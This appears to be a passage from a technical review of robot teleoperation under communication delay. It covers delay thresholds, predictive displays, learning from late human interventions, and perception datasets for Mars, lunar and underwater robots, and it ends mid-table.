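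Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. The experimenters delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. They recorded the robot's average speed and its average distance from the ideal path, and measured the drivers' brain activity with scalp electrodes.

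People drove more slowly and less accurately as the delay grew. Chen and colleagues compared each delay with the next and found the first statistically significant loss of both speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms, in ways that other studies have linked to greater mental effort. One explanation is that the drivers could compensate for a short delay by concentrating harder, but that this stopped being enough at around 250 ms.

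Chen and colleagues also conclude that mental effort reaches its ceiling at about 400 ms, and suggest this as the maximum delay for such systems. The evidence for a ceiling is weak. They found no significant difference between 400 and 500 ms, but a study of ten people can easily miss a real difference. For speed, their confidence interval includes a further loss between 400 and 500 ms as large as the one between 200 and 300 ms. The drivers had also practised only without delay, so they might have coped better with practice under delay.

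Estimates of the tolerable delay vary much more for surgery. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a link with a delay of 155 ms. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* lists earlier estimates ranging from 250 ms to 1 second. One of them, 330 ms, came from the judgement of surgeons who had operated on a pig, without statistics on how their performance changed.

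To get a firmer figure, that study used a general-purpose robot arm instead of a surgical one. Twelve men steered its tip through eight small gates arranged in a square about 10 cm wide. The experimenters added delays of up to 2.5 seconds to the equipment's existing video delay of 250 to 500 ms. When the added delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, operators began to alternate between moving and pausing, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When the experimenters set a 90-second limit and signalled when to pass each gate, errors kept growing as the added delay rose beyond 1.5 seconds, and some operators could not finish in time.

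The study puts the threshold at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, but this figure is uncertain too. In the trials with a time limit, the differences between delays were not significant across all twelve participants, only among those with experience of remote control or three-dimensional video games. Practice also distorted the earlier trials. When the delays came in increasing order, participants finished faster at 2 and 2.5 seconds than at 1.5, presumably because they had learned the course. Their errors were larger when the order was random.

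Recent telesurgery on patients has mostly avoided such delays. In the Chinese trials by Wang and colleagues and by Tai and colleagues, the mean network delay was under 50 ms. These trials test whether remote surgery works over a fast link, but they cannot show how much delay a surgeon can tolerate, because no operation came near the limit.

The table compares the thresholds.

| Task | Delay at the threshold | What changed | Source |
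|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated robot | 100–200 ms | brain activity | Chen and colleagues |
| Driving a simulated robot | 200–300 ms | speed and accuracy | Chen and colleagues |
| Operating on a pig | 330 ms | surgeons' judgement of safety | earlier experiment described in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* |
| Steering a robot arm through gates | 1.5–2.0 s, added to the video delay | strategy, then accuracy under time pressure | *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* |

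### Why the thresholds differ

The thresholds differ partly because the experiments measured different things. A driver's brain activity can change at delays too short to affect the driving, and a surgeon may call a delay unsafe even if it causes no errors. When performance declines gradually, the threshold also depends on statistical power. The first statistically significant loss appears at a shorter delay if an experiment has more participants or compares delays that are further apart.

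The tasks also differ in how far the robot moves during the delay and how much error they allow. At half a metre per second, a robot covers 15 cm in 0.3 seconds, which hardly matters on a path with a metre to spare on either side. A gripper moving at 1 cm per second covers only 3 mm in that time, but that is the entire clearance between the peg and the smaller hole in Black's experiment.

Operators can often slow down to make a delay easier to handle, as Chen and colleagues' drivers did. Slowing down reduces the distance the robot travels unseen and makes each correction gentler, which control theory requires as the delay grows. Operators lose this option when a task has a deadline, as the gate experiment showed when the experimenters set the pace. A delay threshold measured in an unhurried laboratory task may therefore be far too high for a vehicle in traffic.

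The kind of delay matters too. *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2020) compared a robot that starts late with one that starts immediately but moves slowly. The robot arm copied the operator's arm movements. People used it to put foam blocks in a bin, stir in a cake pan and trace the letters "hri" on a poster. Normally the arm responded after about 90 ms. The experimenters increased this to 250, 500 or 750 ms, or reduced the robot's top speed until it lagged by about as much.

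People quickly learned to work with a robot that started moving at once but slowly. They found no strategy for one that started moving only after a delay. Operators can adjust to the slow robot because they see immediately which way it is going, but by the time the delayed robot moves, the operator's arm is already somewhere else. Two systems with the same average lag can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to control.

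Rakita and colleagues also mention that surgeons have completed robotic tasks with a delay of 500 ms, twice the conventional limit of 250 ms, and that people vary considerably in how they cope with delay. Experience explains some of this variation. In the gate experiment, experienced people made smaller errors than novices, and their errors rose more steadily with delay. But Cardinaels and colleagues cite a study in which even experienced operators needed extra time to adapt when the delay changed unexpectedly.

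### Showing where the robot will be

A computer can try to show operators in advance where the robot will end up, so that they don't lose time waiting to see. Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, describes a predictive display for a remote arm. It draws the arm's calculated position as a line figure over the delayed video, showing where the real arm will be when the operator's latest commands arrive. The video shows the arm in that position one round trip after the operator gave the command. If the operator stops moving, the arm in the video catches up with the line figure.

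Sheridan reports that this display reliably reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" with delays of 1 to 3 seconds. Completion time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that people worked 50 to 150% faster, which would have saved between a third and three fifths of the time.

Such a display shows the operator that the command is on its way, where the robot should end up and, by comparison with the video, how far reality differs from the prediction. Cardinaels and colleagues tested which of these kinds of information helps. Their 24 participants, all new to remote control, drove a simulated robot across a lunar landscape with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds. Each participant drove once with each of four displays, and the experimenters varied the order so that practice would not favour any of them.

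One display showed only the delayed video. The "Network" display added four timelines, one for each arrow key. When the driver pressed a key, a green block appeared at the left end of its timeline and moved to the right end, arriving just as the video showed the command taking effect. The "Path" display instead drew the robot's predicted route, with one line for each side's wheels and one for the centre. The "Envelope" display drew a cone around the predicted route, wide enough to include the worst deviation that wheel slip, slopes and other disturbances could cause in the simulation.

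The drivers had to reach a target within 300 seconds. Cardinaels and colleagues counted every pause of at least 2.56 seconds between inputs as move-and-wait. After each drive, the drivers rated how mentally demanding it had been from 0 to 20.

| Display | Mean time | Drives not finished | Mean number of long pauses | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 198.5 s | 2 of 24 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
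| Network (command timing) | 204.2 s | 4 of 24 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Path (predicted route) | 138.3 s | 0 of 24 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Envelope (route with possible error) | 184.8 s | 2 of 24 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

With the predicted route, people finished about 30% faster than with video alone, paused less than half as often and found the task much easier. These differences were statistically significant. Showing the timing of the commands made no measurable difference. The Envelope display made the task feel easier, but people were not significantly faster with it than with video alone.

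The participants' comments suggest why. With the timelines, they knew when the robot would turn but still had to work out where it would be by then, whereas the Path display showed them. One person used the training period to measure how far the robot moved or turned for a full bar. Others, when they had no help, imagined a "ghost car" driving ahead of the video, which worked until the terrain pushed the robot off its expected course.

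The result for the Envelope display is harder to explain, because the middle of the cone was the same predicted route. Some participants found the cone useful for spotting rocks but too wide to steer by, and one mostly looked at the middle of its far edge. Perhaps seeing every place the robot could end up makes it harder for a driver to choose one. Cardinaels and colleagues suggest keeping the single line but shortening it when the prediction becomes less reliable, though they have not yet tested this.

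Cardinaels and colleagues also found that each additional pause went with about 4 seconds of extra driving time. The move-and-wait formula would predict 2.8 seconds (the delay plus 0.2 seconds for reacting), but the typical pause lasted over 3 seconds. They conclude that the number of pauses determined how long a drive took, but pauses explain only part of the 60 seconds that the Path display saved compared with video alone. Drives with the display had only about four fewer pauses, which at 4 seconds each account for 16 seconds. The other 44 seconds must have come from something else, such as shorter hesitations or fewer wrong turns.

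The experiment probably overstates the benefit of predictive displays in some respects. The delay was constant, the terrain did not change, and nothing but the robot moved. The computer took the robot's position directly from the simulation, whereas a real rover has to estimate it. The experimenters did not measure accuracy separately, because cliffs and barriers kept the robot near its route. A real lunar rover also has a delay two to four times as long, which leaves more time for wheel slip to make the prediction wrong.

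However, the participants were all novices with at most 90 seconds of training per display. Trained operators may already have a good sense of how the robot responds and gain less from seeing its route, but the experiment did not test this.

### Letting the robot do the precise part

With a predictive display, the human still does all the steering. Delay adds the most time to precise positioning, so another remedy is to let the robot do that part itself.

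McCandlish tested this in 1966 on one of the first computers that could run such a task in real time. The operator moved a pair of on-screen fingers to pick up a block and place it in a hole. The operator could steer with two knobs or hand control to one of three small programs. The first picked up the block, the second searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block to the ground and let go.

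The searching program worked by touch. It lowered the block until the block touched the ground and stored the height. Then it lifted the block, moved it to the right and lowered it again, repeating this until the block sank below the stored height, which meant it had entered the hole. A human would have had to wait after each attempt, but the program ran at the robot's end of the link, so it did not. The operator could take back control at any time.

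McCandlish concluded that this form of supervisory control had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand. The evidence comes from three people, all friends of his, working in a flat world with one block. The programs also fitted the task exactly, since he had written them for it.

McCandlish also tried showing the operators occasional still pictures instead of continuous video, and this did not seem to hurt their performance. Someone who moves and waits needs to see the result of each movement but gains little from watching it happen. An undersea vehicle with too little bandwidth for video might therefore still send enough pictures for a human to guide it, as long as the scene doesn't change between pictures.

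*Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews thirty years of research on teleoperation under delay and describes a range of ways to divide the work between operator and robot. The robot may control only how firmly it presses on contact, or it may carry out larger parts of the task alone.

In 2025, Güleçyüz and colleagues proposed a shared-control method that adjusts the division of authority between human and robot to the delay. The reasoning is that a command that is 50 ms old still fits the scene, while one that is 2 seconds old may not, so the robot should act more autonomously as the link gets slower. But this makes the robot most independent when the human is least able to see what it is doing. If the robot's perception is wrong, giving it more authority will make the error worse, and a smooth movement towards the wrong object may look like success until the delayed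 picture arrives.

### Networks or people as the bottleneck

Varga and Haidegger argued in 2026 that human factors now limit teleoperation more than networks do. Experiments over fast links on Earth largely support this. In Wang and colleagues' surgical trial, the network delay was less than a quarter of the 0.2 seconds that Sheridan and Ferrell allowed for a reaction. Halving that delay would save a surgeon almost no time, while a clearer picture or better training might help a great deal.

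In remote driving, the importance of network delay depends on the operator's role. Robotaxi links have round-trip delays of about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, which includes the range where Chen and colleagues' drivers first became slower and less accurate. This delay still limits operators who steer a car directly, but when they only respond to the car's requests for help, the seconds they spend reading the scene and deciding what to do matter much more.

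Beyond Earth, signals in transit take up most of the time, so the argument is wrong if it means that people do. In the earlier example, with 5 seconds of work and four waits, the move-and-wait formula puts the share of time spent in transit at 64% for the Moon's minimum delay and over 80% for VIPER's delay. For Mars, the share is more than 99% even when the planet is closest. The operator's reaction time matters just as little on undersea links, where a picture can take minutes to transmit.

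Human factors still matter over long distances because they affect how many round trips an operator has to wait for. In Cardinaels and colleagues' experiment, all the drivers had the same delay, and a better display alone saved them 30% of their time. With a rover on Mars, an operator who thinks twice as fast saves seconds or minutes per exchange, but one who can give a single good instruction instead of four saves three round trips, or between 24 minutes and 2.4 hours.

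## Experiments on training robots from late corrections

A robot that learns from a correction may not need the same one again, which saves a round trip every time the situation recurs. But a late correction may show the robot how to get out of trouble without showing how to avoid it.

### Learning by copying

The simplest way to train a robot from human examples is behavioural cloning. Engineers record an expert doing the task and train a model to predict the expert's action from the sensor data. The trained model is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions.

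Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why small errors compound. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encountered. One wrong action can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and may keep making mistakes until the end. The upper limit on the expected number of mistakes over T steps is therefore T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the limit is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

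More recordings of the expert don't solve this problem, a form of distribution shift. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a racetrack in a video game. Extra laps by the human expert did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly identical. In *Super Mario Bros.*, their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The learner often got stuck against an obstacle because no example showed how to get free.

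DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") lets the learner drive. The expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner gets into, and the learner is retrained on all the examples collected so far. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off. The limit on the extra penalty from mistakes becomes roughly uTε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The improvement is large when an expert can recover within a few steps, and it disappears when a single mistake ruins the rest of the run.

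DAgger is awkward for human experts because the robot carries out their actions only some of the time, or never. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may perceive a lag and start to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide who drives. The human watches, takes over when the robot enters a state that looks unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

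Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and behavioural cloning had one collision each, but DAgger left the road once and behavioural cloning six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these are too few events to settle which method is best. Newer methods still collect takeovers in this way, though many combine them with reinforcement learning. According to a footnote in *HG-DAgger*, the method does not suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly spot danger and react, and a slow link makes this true of many tasks.

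### What a late takeover teaches

A hypothetical robot drifts right at 10 cm per second on a straight track with 1 m of clearance on each side. A prompt expert takes over after one second, when the robot is 10 cm off the line, and steers gently back. A late expert takes over after nine seconds, when it is 90 cm off, and turns hard to keep it on the track.

Both recordings include a moment when the robot is 10 cm off the line, but in the late recording the robot is already heading back by then. Only the expert who corrects promptly shows what to do when the robot is 10 cm off and still drifting outwards. A robot that learns from the late recording may let every small drift grow, swerve at the edge and start drifting again.

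*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reports similar behaviour in a one-tenth-scale car. After training with HG-DAgger, the car took a sharp corner without collisions but weaved. Its steering was about twice as jerky as the human expert's, probably because the training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. The paper also gives a counterexample in which a policy copies every recovery perfectly but is still very bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

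Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how delays in intervention affect training. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three equal-sized sets of interventions. It scored 4,165 points with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Later interventions produced a worse policy here, even though they start from more varied situations, which might be expected to make a policy more robust.

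### Finding the action to blame

Late takeovers also create a credit assignment problem, because it is unclear which of the robot's actions led to the intervention. If a robot acts ten times per second and the human takes over three seconds after a mistake, the robot takes 30 actions in between, and many of them may be harmless.

Spencer and colleagues address late corrections with a fixed rule. As long as the human does not intervene, the robot's actions count as good enough. The last 15 actions before a takeover count as bad, and the robot should copy the actions the human then takes. With this rule, the small car needed more human input than with HG-DAgger before it stopped colliding (311 samples instead of 223), but its steering became much smoother. They chose 15 steps because the car's controller planned that far ahead, which was usually much longer than the expert's reaction time.

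The rule fails when the expert intervenes so late that the original mistake falls outside the window and counts as good driving. A longer window, however, penalises harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps with late human experts and found that the 30 steps before an intervention mixed mistakes with harmless actions too much for a single label.

### Learning from Delayed Interventions

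The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), starts with a model of the human supervisor. In this model, each action a in a situation s has a cost, and the supervisor adds up the costs over a window of the last w steps. The supervisor takes over when

c(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c(sₜ, aₜ) > α

where α is the intervention threshold. An attentive supervisor has a low threshold and a distracted one a high threshold. If drifting costs 0.1 per step, a supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and one with a threshold of 2 at the twenty-first. A grave error can exceed even a high threshold at once. Slow errors may never do so, because old costs drop out of the window. With w = 30, a drift that costs 0.05 per step would never trigger the second supervisor.

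The program cannot observe the threshold, so the supervisor rates each intervention afterwards on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake. A 2 means, for example, that it would have crashed within 10 steps. A 3 means it needed immediate rescue, and a 4 means it had crashed or could no longer be saved. The scale is coarse because people are poor at giving exact numbers.

Next, the program compares pairs of trajectory segments, each as long as the window. Suppose segment A ended in an intervention and segment B did not. A's total cost then exceeded its threshold, while B's stayed within its own. If A's threshold was at least as high as B's, A's total cost must have been higher. If A's threshold was lower, either segment could have had the higher total cost, because a strict supervisor may have interrupted a smaller error than a lax one allowed.

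From these pairs, a model learns a cost for every action. If C_A and C_B are the total costs it assigns to the two segments, then

P(A costs more than B) = e^(C_A) / (e^(C_A) + e^(C_B))

Training adjusts the costs until this formula gives the known answers a high probability. Edging towards another car occurs mostly before interventions, so its cost rises without anyone having to identify which of the 30 actions was the mistake. Staying in lane occurs in both kinds of segment, so a high cost for it would not help tell them apart.

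The comparisons determine only differences in cost, because adding the same amount to the cost of every step would leave the probabilities unchanged. A second training term therefore adds random errors to the expert's actions and requires the cost to equal the size of the error, so the expert's own action has zero cost.

Finally, the program trains the policy π to minimise

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

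plus a term that keeps the model's parameters small. The second part penalises differences from the expert's action a*, and applies only where the expert was driving. The first part applies everywhere, so the policy also learns from the drift that nobody corrected in time.

### Driving and humanoid results

Human experts supervised three driving tasks in a simple traffic simulator. The table compares LfDI with HG-DAgger and with the fixed-window rule of Spencer and colleagues. A drive failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

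| Task and measure | HG-DAgger | Fixed window | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance (simulator units) | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway: failed drives | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout: completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: failed drives | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection: completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection: failed drives | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The advantage is large on the highway, where LfDI learned from more than 2,200 interventions. At the intersection, it is only about as large as the variation between results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road there, which limited how many drives any policy could complete.

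Unlike HG-DAgger, LfDI also used the supervisors' ratings and some unsupervised drives in which every crash automatically received a 4. On the highway task, the distance fell from 928 to 833 when Zhu and colleagues removed the unsupervised drives. It fell to 706 when they replaced the ratings with the thresholds they had asked the supervisors to aim for, so about half the advantage over HG-DAgger depended on ratings of how late each intervention actually was.

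Neither part of the learned cost worked alone. Using only the pairwise comparisons gave a distance of 381, as did using only the added-error term. The timing of interventions apparently helps only if demonstrations also show what good driving looks like. Using several cost models together raised the distance to 970.

Humanoids are too hard for people to steer, so in that test a program acted as the expert. With 150 late interventions, LfDI scored 3,863 and HG-DAgger scored 3,344. LfDI thus recovered about 63% of the points HG-DAgger lost to late interventions, but it still scored lower than HG-DAgger with prompt interventions.

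### What simulated experts leave out

A simulated expert intervenes according to a rule a researcher has written. *RLIF* (2023) tests several such rules and cautions that even its more sophisticated one may not fully represent real people. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with the behaviour of eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm.

The people took over when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and rarely in response to a single bad action, so even attentive supervisors correct with some delay. After a typical human correction, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best action. In 30% of takeovers, the human moved the robot further from success. The simulated humanoid expert made no such errors, and LfDI assumes that everything an expert does has zero cost.

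Such differences can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods with real supervisors and again with simulated ones. Simulating supervisors with a rule that reacts to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, whereas a rule based on stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly. The human ranking came from only four people and two tasks, and more than four in five of the progress rule's predictions of individual interventions were false alarms.

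The paper's method treats corrections as hints about what to try rather than as actions to copy, and it worked on real robots. In one test, a two-armed robot trained with it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. The supervisors in these tests watched the robot without a communication delay, so the results do not show how people intervene when what they see is out of date.

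It is also unclear how trust affects when people intervene. Zhu and colleagues assumed that people come to trust a better robot and intervene later, so they raised the target threshold as their robots improved. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that in an earlier study of theirs, people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

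### Timing as evidence of the person's goal

Wang and colleagues used data from that study to test whether the timing of a correction reveals what the person wants. In the study, 120 people supervised a robot arm that placed blocks into holes of matching colours. The arm sometimes missed or headed for the wrong hole, and people could correct it by grabbing the gripper and moving it. The data included 3,585 corrections.

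A model first learned how likely people are to intervene at each moment of a movement, given a goal. Bayes' rule then reverses the question. If all goals are equally likely beforehand,

P(goal | time of correction, movement) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, movement)

Suppose the arm heads for the red hole and the person grabs the arm only near the end. Someone who wanted a hole on the far side of the board would probably have intervened sooner, so the person's goal is more likely to be close to the red hole.

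At the start of a correction, the robot has recorded where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first pushed. Adding the timing of the correction improved the robot's estimate of the goal when the analysis excluded corrections in the last tenth of the movement, but with those included, the estimate was worse than with position alone. Timing didn't improve the estimate once the robot had recorded where the person let go, because people usually let go close to the goal.

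The timing of a correction has limited value over a long link when the correction is a complete instruction. An operator on Earth, for example, sends a Mars rover its destination together with the rest of the correction. Timing matters more when a correction contains little else. Spencer and colleagues prove that their method can learn even from an emergency stop, which would suit a low-bandwidth acoustic link. But a stop command does not show what the robot should have done, so the robot depends on the command's timing to work out what went wrong.

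### Subtracting the delay on the link

People in these experiments corrected the robot late because they were distracted, reacted slowly, or waited to see whether it would recover. No outside instrument measures this lateness directly, which is why LfDI collects ratings. But engineers can often measure the delay on a communication link. If each command includes the timestamp of the picture on the operator's screen, the robot can calculate how old that picture was, even when the delay varies.

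Suppose a robot on the Moon records a takeover at 9 seconds, with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds. The operator was responding to a picture from 6.44 seconds or earlier. If the robot acts ten times per second, a rule that labels the last 15 actions before a takeover as bad would label only actions the operator had not yet seen. The robot might even have been correcting itself by then. The window of actions labeled bad should end at 6.44 seconds, and later actions should count as neither good nor bad.

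The same subtraction would restore the timing evidence that Wang and colleagues use. Their model averages over 1.2 seconds, so a robotaxi link's delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds might do little harm even without subtraction. VIPER's delay of 6 to 10 seconds would do far more harm. Subtraction also assumes that people behave as they would without the delay. Operators who know that the link is slow may intervene early as a precaution, so their timing reflects the link as well as the goal. Wang and colleagues' participants touched the arm directly, so their data cannot show how large this effect is.

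Subtracting the delay from a correction's timestamp can fix which actions are blamed for an error, but it doesn't provide the missing demonstrations of how to recover while the error is still small. If the round-trip delay to the Moon is about 2.6 seconds and a fully attentive operator takes 2 seconds to decide, a robot drifting at 10 cm per second is already 46 cm off the line when the correction takes effect. The operator may also steer the recovery by making a short move and waiting to see the result, and a robot that copies the recording could learn to pause unnecessarily.

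The original DAgger can avoid this problem because the expert does not have to be in control. An operator could look through stored pictures after the drive and mark the right action for the moment when the robot was only 10 cm off. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses DAgger, but to train a policy that receives old observations to imitate one that receives current ones. When people label afterwards, they choose worse actions because they don't feel the effects, which is the drawback that led Kelly and colleagues to replace DAgger. The robot must also be able to survive its mistakes while it collects the pictures, which is often true of a slow rover but not of a car in traffic.

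## Benchmark studies of robot perception with little training data

A rover that mistakes sand for bedrock may drive into the sand, even if it steers well. Many newer systems interpret camera images with models trained on images in which someone has labelled the sand, bedrock and rocks. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are sets of labelled images with some held back for testing. For remote robots, these sets are often small and contain few of the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

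### Why labelled images are scarce

The first robot to reach a new place has no images of it to train on, and once it arrives, the communication link limits how many images it can send back. Images already make up most of the data sent from Mars to Earth, according to *REMAC* (2026), a study of image compression. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2019) reports that an undersea vehicle without a cable usually follows a planned route, and people review its data only after it has returned to the surface or a docking station.

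As images accumulate, the shortage of labels becomes the bigger problem. Orbiters have taken millions of images of Mars, but as Purohit, Gajera and colleagues explain in *Mars-Bench* (2025), labelling them often requires experts in geology or planetary science, whereas untrained volunteers can label airports and farmland in satellite images of Earth. Producing a good set of Martian labels can take months or years. One of the boulder datasets in *Mars-Bench* has 39 images for training, 6 for tuning and 4 for testing.

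Dangerous situations are especially rare in the data, partly because operators try to avoid them. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note that NASA's Perseverance rover has seldom slipped badly, and that collecting more examples would probably require unsafe driving. In *VAD4Space*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) describe a set of lunar images whose creators began with seven categories, including rockfalls and landslides, but kept three because most of the rarer categories had too few examples.

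When the communication delay is long, a robot acts on a perception error before an operator can stop it. Perseverance takes a new pair of images about once per metre and uses them to plan its path. At the pace of its December 2025 drive, it would use 13 to 79 new pairs during one signal round trip to Earth.

### Datasets from Mars, the Moon and the seabed

JPL researchers released AI4Mars, the first large set of labelled images of Martian ground, in 2021. *MANTLE* (Durai and Doran, 2026) reports that it has about 326,000 labels on 35,000 images from the rovers Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, with ten volunteers labelling each image. *Mars Terrain Segmentation with Less Labels* (Goh, Chen and Wilson, 2022) used the Curiosity images, with 16,064 for training and 322 for testing. Volunteers had marked soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks in the Curiosity images, and three experts had to agree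 on the label of every pixel in the test images.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *nnMNet*, describe the volunteers' labels as inconsistent and inaccurate at the borders, and Durai and Doran found the outlines of small boulders especially coarse. Later projects averaged the outlines of 24 professional annotators, or labelled only pixels that people were sure about. Labelling only those pixels makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because ambiguous ground is not scored.

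Many of these benchmarks measure intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, a model might mark 100 pixels as boulder when the real boulder also covers 100 pixels. If 80 pixels overlap, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

Durai and Doran built a new boulder dataset from Curiosity's images. A vision-language model removed the images without boulders. SAM 2, a general model for outlining objects, then outlined the boulders in the rest, and people corrected its work. This produced 6,232 images for training and tuning. The final test used 53 images from later in the mission, when the rover had reached different terrain. The IoU fell slightly, from 0.753 on the tuning images to 0.735 on the test images.

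Several recent lunar datasets come from simulators, where the correct label for every pixel is known. *LuSNAR* (2024) provides nine simulated landscapes, and *LuSeg* (2025) adds images with obstacles above and below ground level. *MARE* (2026) recorded 25 simulated drives and tested three standard models on them. All three did much better on shadows than on objects. With a camera that counts single photons, the IoU was 0.71 for shadows but only 0.33 for shadowed ground, probably because dark soil in shadow reflects so little light.

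The table compares four of these datasets. The scores use different classes and images, so they do not show which task is harder.

| Dataset | Images | Who or what made the labels | IoU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarsScapes | 20,800 from Curiosity | people with software help | 0.88, average over classes | Lee and Chen |
| SynMars-TW | 19,000 simulated | simulator | 0.87, average over classes | Lee and Chen |
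| Curiosity boulders | 6,232, plus 53 for the final test | SAM 2, corrected by people | 0.735 | Durai and Doran |
| MARE | 25 simulated lunar drives | simulator | 0.85 for shadows, 0.57–0.60 for objects | *MARE* |

Human labels for underwater photographs can miss most of the animals in them. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of RUOD, a collection of real underwater photographs. In the 4,260 images they studied, the original labels marked 34,433 sea cucumbers, sea urchins, scallops and starfish. Professional annotators later relabelled the same images and marked 72,982, including almost four times as many scallops as before.

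The annotators had corrected some kinds of image far more than others. For each image, Wille and colleagues divided the number of labels added or removed by the original number of labels. The average was 2.8 for images with small animals, about four times the average for images with large ones. It was 2.9 for dark images and 1.1 for bright ones. Moving a label far enough counts as both a removal and an addition, so these figures overstate how many animals the first annotators missed. Even so, the labels were clearly least reliable for dark images and small animals, which would also be the hardest for a robot to see.

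### Training with few labels

One remedy is to let a model learn from unlabelled images first. In contrastive pretraining, a program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it. A network turns every copy into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for copies of the same image and different for copies of different images. If s₊ is the similarity between the two matching copies, training minimises

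−log( e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ) )

where the sum runs over all other copies in the batch, including the matching one, and τ controls how strongly the most similar copies count. No labels are necessary. Afterwards, engineers add a small output stage and train the network on the few labelled images they have.

Goh and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 161 labelled images, 1% of the training set. It classified 91.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 81.9% for the same kind of network without pretraining, so pretraining halved the errors. The comparison favours the pretrained network, because the other network started from random values, whereas engineers commonly start from a network already trained on labelled photographs.

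The pretraining images were ordinary photographs from Earth. Purohit and colleagues also found that a model pretrained on 14 million general photographs classified Martian images better than three models pretrained on satellite images of Earth, which seem a closer match. The general model may have done better because it was pretrained on at least 14 times as many images, or on more varied ones, so the result does not show that Mars-specific pretraining is useless. *MarsRecon* (2026) has since begun such pretraining on unlabelled images from Mars orbit.

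Purohit and colleagues also trained models on 1% to 100% of the labels in their datasets. More labels generally helped, but the gain varied greatly between datasets. U-Net, a fairly simple network design, marked regions in images better than newer designs did for most training set sizes.

Without any Mars-specific training, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o Mini scored 0.84 and 0.70 at naming the terrain types in rover images, but only 0.41 and 0.51 at naming types of crater. The scores range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed classes and false ones. Naming crater types requires specialist knowledge, whereas sand, rock and sky also appear in everyday photographs. Both were small models from the spring of 2025, so current ones may do much better.

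A little extra training can also improve a general model. *UW-VOS* (2026) collected 1,431 underwater videos and used them to adapt SAM 2. Training small added modules, with about 2% of the parameters, gave better results than retraining the whole model. When there are few examples, changing less of a model may preserve more of what it learned earlier.

### Moving a model to new ground

A robot's surroundings often differ from its training images. Olivi, Santero Mormile and Tartaglione (2025) measured the effect of this distribution shift in *Efficient Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Space Applications*. They used 9,766 computer-generated images of the Moon to train a model to distinguish rocks, safe terrain and sky, then tested it on real photographs of the Moon and Mars.

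The study measures balanced accuracy, which is the average share of pixels recognised correctly in each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The model scored 95% on new synthetic images, 82% on real photographs of the Moon and 34% on AI4Mars. A model that labelled every pixel as safe terrain would score 33%.

The researchers then adapted the model with labelled images from each new place. One method retrained the whole model. Another added adapters, small correction layers between the existing ones, and trained only those. An engineer can send just the adapters to a robot that already has the rest of the model. The table also includes a new model trained without the synthetic images.

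| Training | Real Moon | AI4Mars | MarsData-V2 | Update to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Moon only | 82.1% | 34.1% | 57.6% | none |
| New model, real images only | 85.4% | 87.9% | 87.0% | whole model |
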